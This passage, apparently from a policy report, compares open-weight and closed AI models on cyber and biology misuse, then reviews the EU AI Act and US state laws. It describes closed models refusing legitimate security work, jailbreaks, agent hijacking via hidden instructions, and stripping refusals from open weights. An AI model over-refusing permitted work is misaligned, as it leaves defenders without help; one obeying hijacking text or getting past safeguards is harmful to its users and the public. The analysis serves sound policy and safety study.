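The closed model's safeguards may not work as well as the company hopes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many kinds of request) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that runs its own model can fix such a weakness. Suppose the 1,000 attempts come evenly over a year, and a jailbreak lets everything through for two weeks before the company fixes it. Harmful successes then rise from 30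 to about 52. If the jailbreak works all year, they rise to 600, three times as many as with the open model.

Account bans matter because a determined user could otherwise keep trying. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three tries, the chance falls to 14%, unless the user can easily open a new one.

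People the closed model refuses can also switch to the open one, as with fake nudes. If they retry all 950 blocked attempts on the open model, 190 succeed, raising the total number of successes from 30 to 220. How much one company's safeguards protect the public therefore depends partly on what other companies release.

### Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its language model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested the model on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could help with either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, The Next Web reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. The unfinished benchmark is still useful evidence about risk, because an attacker with the same access would probably have run into the same refusals.

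The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found more resistance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains these results:

| What CAISI tested | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | Refused most of them, even with a publicly known jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw | Refused none |
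| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Publicly known attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent | Resisted all of them |

The first two rows differ mainly in how the evaluators described the work. CAISI worded the 30 requests to make their malicious purpose clear, but the exploit tasks had no such wording. Security teams also build exploits to test their own systems, so the task alone doesn't always reveal a bad purpose. This kind of refusal stops only people who state their intentions, which may also explain why SaferAI saw no refusals.

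CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works against its own user. Resistance to hijacking helps honest people who run a downloaded copy, since they have no reason to remove it, but it gives the public little protection from an owner who wants to misuse the model. CAISI tried to misuse GLM-5.2 only through prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

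GLM-5.2 was also much less capable than the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building exploits for known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it scored 21%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI had switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards for this test, so the public versions would be less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. If we treat the scores as success rates, Opus 4.8's safeguards would have to block about 44% of such work to make it no more useful than GLM-5.2. This is a rough comparison, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress.

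A joint British and American test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, found a large gap in ability and minimal safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench and the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used in April.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
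| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Full takeovers of the network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which completed 11 steps on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

In the first row, Kimi K3 is like the open model in the invented example that cannot do the task. It never achieved full control, so its weak safeguards made no difference to that result. In the network attack, by contrast, 100 unblocked attempts at Kimi K3's rate would give 10 takeovers, and 100 at the best closed model's rate would give 70. Safeguards would have to block about 86% of the closed model's attempts to bring its total down to 10. These rates are very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The network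 also had a deliberately planted weakness and no active defenders.

A result of zero may not last, either, because other people can improve an open model after its release. Moonshot AI's own update to Kimi K3 shows how large the improvement can be. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A hobbyist couldn't afford to repeat that work on a model with nearly three trillion parameters, but a large company or a government might, and it wouldn't need Moonshot's permission.

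### How far open models are behind

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag from an index of general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

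Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla, a software organisation that campaigns for openness, cites an average gap of about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, examines its successor, GLM-5.3.

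| Source | Ability | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | General | Average of open models | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened by mid-2026. Barry's later estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because it used different tests. But open models may be further behind in hacking than in general ability, and a regulator who looked only at a general index could miss that.

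All of these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public could use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open model had similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but their point about timing agrees with the government tests.

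Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in danger. Within a single generation, OpenAI's models went from never taking over the UK's hardest simulated network to taking it over in every completed run. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one of them might be able to do the same by about mid-2027. That is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

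Cost also matters because cheaper models allow more attempts. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as Claude or GLM-5.2, and repeating an attack doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. But if failures are partly due to chance, 70 attempts can make up for a much lower success rate.

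### Measuring what a release adds

Even a dangerous open model may add little risk if people can already do the same harm in other ways. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea of marginal risk into a method. An assessor works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
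3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Many alarming claims fail at the fourth step. A study may show that a model answers questions about a dangerous subject correctly without checking whether a search engine gives the same answers. The laboratory trial with beginners avoided this mistake by giving the control group internet access. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of the steps, so there was too little evidence to determine how much risk open models added overall. They were more concerned about fake sexual images, which people were already making with open models, than about automated searches for software flaws.

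The US government took a similar position in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on models with widely available weights. The report concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restrictions, but it didn't rule out later ones. The NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

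The evidence on software flaws has changed a great deal since then. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox. Firefox's developers publish a fix before all users receive it, and during that short time the fix can reveal the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

Under the 2024 method, this threat isn't new, because skilled attackers could already study published fixes. But an open model can now do much of the skilled work at a price many criminals could afford. The fifth step suggests defending against this by delivering fixes faster or publishing them later. Lee's result doesn't show how many criminals are doing this or how many people they have harmed, but it does mean a government could no longer rely on the lack of evidence from 2024.

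US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. A national ban would do little about models that foreign companies have already published.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a guide to policy, because the baseline moves with every release. Suppose the best open model succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time, and ten companies then release models in turn, each three percentage points better than the last. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but together they raise the success rate to 35%. An assessor can account for the total increase by also comparing each new model with the best open model available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

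Developers also have less reason to be cautious as the models anyone can download improve. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking ability, it scored 81% on Moonshot's own test, while DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7%. A criminal could use DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot's restraint would have protected the public more if DeepSeek had limited its model too.

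### What openness is good for

Developers lose control over a model when its weights can be downloaded, which worries regulators but has practical benefits for many users. A hospital that downloads a model can analyse patient records without sending them to another company. A welfare office can keep using the exact version that an auditor approved, because the developer can't change or withdraw it. In both cases, open weights can help protect people's rights, including their right to privacy.

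Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. When the British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3, its weights were not yet public, and Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that auditors with full access can also estimate what a model could do after somebody modifies it, which they can't learn from its answers alone.

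An auditor who has a model's weights can measure whether it treats women's job applications worse than men's, but may not be able to find out why without the training data. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, such as studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Another argument for releasing weights is that it increases competition. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. Open models also reach people whom a large company may see no profit in serving. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa can use a small model on a phone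 to diagnose cassava disease without a mobile signal.

A wider choice of models could also make it less likely that one model's mistakes lead every employer to reject the same applicants, as long as employers don't all download the same open model.

The argument about defence is the most disputed. Hugging Face, which runs the largest model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Closed models can also hinder defenders by refusing legitimate security work. The refusals that kept SaferAI from finishing its test could also delay a hospital's security team, unless the model's developer has approved that team for special access.

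SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says the case for defence is overstated because attackers adapt faster. Papadatos' example, reported by The Next Web, is that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Suppose both get the same model on the same day and find the same flaw. If the gang needs a week to use the flaw and the hospital needs six weeks to fix it, the hospital is exposed for five weeks. If the hospital gets the model six weeks before the gang, it isn't exposed. So defenders gain most from a capable model when they have it first, which an immediate open release rules out.

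Not all of these benefits require the most capable models to be open. A model for diagnosing cassava disease poses little risk of cyberattack, and a welfare office may not need a model that can write exploits. The conflict is sharpest for general-purpose models near the frontier, whose programming skills are useful to ordinary users, defenders and attackers alike.

### Protections that travel with the weights

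A developer can't monitor a model after someone downloads it, but it can limit the dangerous knowledge in a model before release, mainly by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI's researchers consider this filtering and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for open models.

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of dangerous text. Filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences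 added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Such filtering leaves a model with much less of the relevant knowledge, and restoring it takes data, computing power and skill. A model that only refuses still has the knowledge, so a user who gets past the refusal can reach it. In the formula, filtering lowers the success rate rather than the share of requests that get through.

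However, *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in the text it is reading, for example when a user supplies it or a search tool retrieves it. Kimi K3 also has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and a much larger model might be able to infer some of the filtered information from the rest of what it knows.

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in a large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training and compared the result with a version trained with that material. Constantin reports the scores, which are the percentages of tasks solved on Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws.

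| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts made the released model safer than it might have been, lowering its score by about a tenth. If 1,000 people each tried one such task, about 810 would succeed instead of 905. But even with the cuts, the rest of the new training more than doubled the previous model's score, so the released model is much more capable of attacks than the one it replaced.

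There are two likely reasons the effect was so small. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so cuts to the later training could not remove what the older model had already learned. Hacking is also closely related to ordinary programming. A model that gets better at finding and fixing mistakes in software will probably get better at exploiting them too, whereas detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses helps little with most other tasks. If so, filtering will work better for biology than for hacking, though one company's result isn't enough to establish this.

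Filtering also has drawbacks for developers. AISI points out that filters make mistakes on such large amounts of text and can lower the quality of the data. A filter could remove too little to make the model safe, or so much that the model becomes worse at medicine or at defending computers. Filtering has to happen before or during training, so it can't correct a model that a company has already released.

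### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later. While the model is only hosted, the developer can watch how people use it, let outsiders test it, and still decide not to publish the weights. After publishing them, it can only stop further downloads.

Chinese companies used short versions of this approach in 2026. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American evaluators published their assessment on 23 July, which left four days to act on it. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 12 days. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the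 evaluation.

TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after evaluators had found that its safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks. The release may have been defensible, since Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models. After GLM-5.3 was released, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

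Strengthening a model's refusals is a poor use of the time before an open release, since users can remove them. That time is more useful for finding out what the model could do without refusals and for giving defenders a head start. Two weeks may be enough for a company to fix one serious flaw, but it is very little time for thousands of hospitals and local councils to install the fix.

A longer hosted stage would give them more time, but it would also delay the benefits. A hospital that can't send its records to a hosted service would have to wait for the weights, and a competitor might release something better while a developer waited six months. Developers could give the weights to vetted researchers and security teams first. This would preserve some control, but each additional copy is another chance for a leak, and a leaked model is as hard to recall as one the developer released on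 purpose.

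## How current laws divide AI by capability and by use

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use and general-purpose models mainly by their capabilities, and a product can fall under both sets of rules, one or neither. US states have also tried both approaches, usually in separate laws.

### Systems and their intended use

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in two ways. The first covers products that must already meet EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, that narrowed this category. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health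 or safety.

The other way is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as face recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance
- policing
- migration and asylum
- courts and elections

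This list includes scores that a welfare office uses to reduce or withdraw benefits, however many parameters the model has.

A provider (the company or public body that develops a system and puts it into use or on the market) can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares a file for a person to assess. Software that sorts incoming letters by form number could probably qualify for this exception. The provider must write down its reasons, register the system, and show authorities the reasons if they ask. The exception isn't available for systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, so software that ranks job applicants could not qualify.

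Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must also make the system accurate enough for its purpose. Capability therefore matters for these systems too, but as a requirement the provider must meet once the intended use makes the system high-risk.

### Models and their capabilities

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 51 offers two routes into this stricter group:

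- **High-impact capabilities.** The model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations.
- **Designation.** The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

The Annex XIII criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the number of registered individual users and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

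It is doubtful whether the Commission could designate a weak model because of its reach alone. Hacker and colleagues consider high-impact capabilities necessary in every case, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities. But Article 51 allows designation for "an impact equivalent" to that of the most advanced models, which suggests that reach might be enough. The Commission does not seem to consider the question urgent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that gave low priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk.

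The same note made a review of the compute threshold a priority. The Commission has to update the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the text of Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu. France and Germany have pushed to raise it, which would ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. (Article 52 already lets a company argue that its model is an exception.)

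According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold by April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross it. Regulation 2026/1744 did not change the threshold, which was apparently still 10^25 in early December 2026. The Commission can change it without a new law, but Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object.

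If dozens of models are above the threshold, many of them can't be among the most advanced, so the threshold covers more models than the definition it is supposed to represent. Raising the threshold would fix that mismatch, but would also exempt some models that should still be tested.

### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company is training a language model in March 2027 and realises that the run will use more than 10^25 operations. It has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training isn't finished. Unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception, the company has to test it and reduce its systemic risks. These duties apply whether customers will use the model to write poems or to screen job applicants.

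Three other companies then build products on the model.

| Product | Treatment under the rules for systems |
|---|---|
| An app that summarises meetings | Not high-risk |
| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk, because employment is on the Annex III list |
| Part of a medical device that warns doctors of heart failure | High-risk, if the device needs an outside safety check |

If the hiring company replaces the model with one trained with 10^24 operations, its software is still high-risk. The switch changes only the duties of the model's developer, because the smaller model is below the threshold for systemic risk. The meeting app wouldn't become high-risk even if it switched to the most powerful model on the market.

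An employer could also use an ordinary chatbot instead of specialist software to rank applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer would then have to document and test a product it didn't make.

The chatbot's developer normally has to give the employer documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But under the 2026 amendment, it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. This is fair to a developer that never intended its chatbot for hiring, but it leaves the employer without help from the company that knows the model best.

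### The order in which the rules apply

An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before those duties were due to begin.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with a ban on intimate deepfakes added from 2 December 2026 |
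| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Apart from the outright bans, the EU is enforcing its capability rules first. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that sells biased hiring software won't face the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 16 months after this enforcement began.

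The delay was mostly for practical reasons. Providers of high-risk systems need technical standards that define phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" in terms they can test. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. Many national authorities weren't ready either. The model rules were easier to start because the Commission enforces them itself against far fewer companies.

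The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed those demands without fixing the problem. People who think the duties are about right could object instead that the public has to wait for them to take effect.

Some people will wait much longer for the rules' protection than the new dates suggest. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules begin to apply to it, the rules will cover it only after its design changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling copies of the same design indefinitely without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

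General-purpose models get no such indefinite exemption. Those released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, even if they are unchanged. The exemption for older systems could discourage improvements. If a redesign that reduces bias counts as a significant change, the company that makes it takes on all the duties that a competitor with an unchanged product avoids.

Other laws apply in the meantime. The Dutch court that stopped SyRI relied on the right to private life, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority for misusing nationality data. Both cases came after the harm or intrusion had begun, whereas the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are meant to make providers look for problems beforehand.

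### Can only the most advanced models pose systemic risk?

Under the Act's definition, systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The word "specific" causes most of the trouble. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it:

- **The kind of harm is new.** Only the most advanced models can cause it. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
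- **The level of risk is higher.** Older models can cause the same harm, but the most advanced ones make it significantly more likely or more severe.
- **The advanced models merely have the ability.** Even a common ability, such as writing text, would count. This would include many more harms.

They would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the middle one fits the law best. If an older model gives an attacker a 1% chance of success and the newest gives 10%, the extra danger is specific to the newest model. But if both models wrongly mark down 5% of women's job applications, the harm isn't specific to either, even if it affects a million women.

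False information is particularly hard to fit into this definition. Hacker and colleagues cite studies in which newer models make things up less often than older ones, so the risk may fall as capability rises. More convincing mistakes could still do more harm, but this is difficult to show. Many ordinary chatbots aren't on the Annex III list either. A chatbot that misleads millions of people about their health could therefore escape the stricter duties in both sets of rules.

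A model can also stop meeting the definition as newer models overtake it, even if the same people keep using it in the same way. The compute threshold partly hides this problem, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is still presumed to meet the definition as it ages.

Companies mostly learn what they have to assess from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. It is voluntary, and its chapter on safety is for providers of the most advanced models, as its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Code names four systemic risks that these providers must always assess:

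- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Discrimination isn't one of the four risks. Early drafts included risks to fundamental rights, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary was "never the intention" and that the most influential providers had to assess risks to rights and democracy.

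The final Code is a compromise that requires providers to consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to rights, and mentions discrimination as something to take into account. But the provider makes the initial judgement about whether such a risk is systemic, and has wide discretion to conclude that it isn't. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. They find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased, but argue that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

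According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters justified putting rights second by arguing that a developer can't foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for rights violations.

That division of work is sensible if both groups have duties, but until December 2027 most companies that build hiring or credit tools on such a model have none under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Developers can also test for some kinds of discrimination without knowing who the customers will be. For example, they could give a model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the ratings.

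Hacker and colleagues propose separating two decisions that the Act combines. Lawmakers should first define systemic risk by the harm it can do, whichever model causes it. They should then decide which companies have to assess that risk. The second decision could still depend on compute, benchmark scores, a model's release date or the size of the company, but the law would present the limit as a practical choice and no longer imply that other models are harmless.

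The case for a narrow scope is that companies and regulators need to know which models the rules cover. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, but not whether it will damage "society as a whole". If every model that might cause widespread harm came under the strictest duties, thousands of small developers might have to pay lawyers to find out whether those duties applied to them. The Commission would also have to divide its inspectors among all of them, instead of concentrating on a few companies whose models could do exceptional damage.

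Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons, and their proposal is compatible with a narrow scope. The strictest duties could still apply to the same few companies, which would have to assess the risk of discrimination as well as cyberattacks. Assessments would be longer and more open to dispute, but it would be no harder to know whom the law covers. The law would still not cover weaker models that cause widespread harm. Including them would require a different threshold, such as one based on the number of users.

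### Open-source models

The AI Act treats open-source software more lightly, with three main provisions:

- Open-source AI systems are outside the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban, or have to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- Providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.
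- The exemption for models ends if the model poses systemic risk.

For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about how the model works, and the licence must let people use, modify and share it freely. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use.

The exemption makes sense for documentation, because outsiders can study an open model themselves. It also helps researchers and small companies that couldn't afford much paperwork. But it means that the developer of a downloadable model below the threshold has fewer duties than the developer of an equally capable hosted one, even though the downloadable model's developer can't monitor users or withdraw copies.

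The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so somebody can make an open model much more dangerous without taking on any of the Act's duties for models.

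Very small models may not count as general-purpose. The guidelines generally require that a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The older image model behind many of the variants aimed at real people probably took fewer operations, so the rules for general-purpose models would probably not apply to it. The ban on intimate deepfakes can still apply to a company that sells a product built on that model, because the ban doesn't depend on compute.

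### Software too simple to count as AI

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only to AI. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Because the definition requires inference, a program that only carries out rules written by people is not AI under the Act, even if those rules determine who gets benefits.

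In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on this definition. They exclude four kinds of simple software:

- programs that speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as sorting and filtering a database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that relies on hand-written rules
- simple predictions, such as forecasting next week's sales from the average of past weeks

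The next table applies the definition to systems that governments used before the Act's high-risk rules existed. The answers are interpretations, because no court has classified these systems under the Act.

| System | Would it count as AI? |
|---|---|
| Australia's Robodebt | Probably not, since people wrote the rule and its central calculation was a division |
| SyRI in the Netherlands | Unclear, because the government never disclosed how it chose the warning signs and points |
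| The Dutch childcare benefits model | Probably, because it learned from correct and incorrect applications |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Probably, because the city trained it on past cases |

The Act might therefore not cover a scheme like Robodebt at all, even though it would probably cover a carefully tested model like Smart Check.

Logistic regression is the hardest case. The guidelines mention it in their passage on optimisation and say that such methods don't go beyond basic data processing. Read broadly, this would exempt many of the scores that banks and public offices use. But the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, and banks have long used logistic regression for it.

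A narrower reading fits the Act better. It would exclude regression that speeds up a calculation but not regression trained on past cases to judge people. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. Until it rules, an office has some incentive to describe its score as ordinary statistics, or even to replace it with a cruder formula that officials write by hand.

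EU data protection law reduces this gap because it covers automated processing of personal data, however simple the software is. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision, which the law restricts, when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decision. Under this ruling, a person harmed by a hand-written formula would have some protection, but the office wouldn't have to meet the AI Act's requirements for testing and human oversight.

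### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to the most powerful models, those that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and to be able to shut a model down.

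Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could make the public feel safer than it was, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use AI, including whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing even the simplest tasks.

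ESM3 gives the argument about small models some support, because this protein-design model is far below any of these thresholds but may help with biological attacks. But this is an argument for adding rules, since a bill can reduce the danger from large models without covering every small one. The argument about use is strong for hiring or welfare, where the setting determines most of the harm, but weaker for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A model that can take over a well-protected network is dangerous even if most customers use it to summarise meetings, because one customer may use it for an attack.

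A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is its much lighter duties. Developers must publish information about models above the threshold when they release them, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or create the broad duty of care that SB 1047 would have imposed. This follows Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb that a cruder measure should carry lighter duties.

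New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to resemble California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

Both laws may already fail to cover many of the models they were written for, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan. Anthropic could still have duties under them because of any larger models it has trained.

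### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, by contrast, was based on how AI is used. It covered systems that make or help make important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, regardless of the model's size. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users would have had to assess the effects every year.

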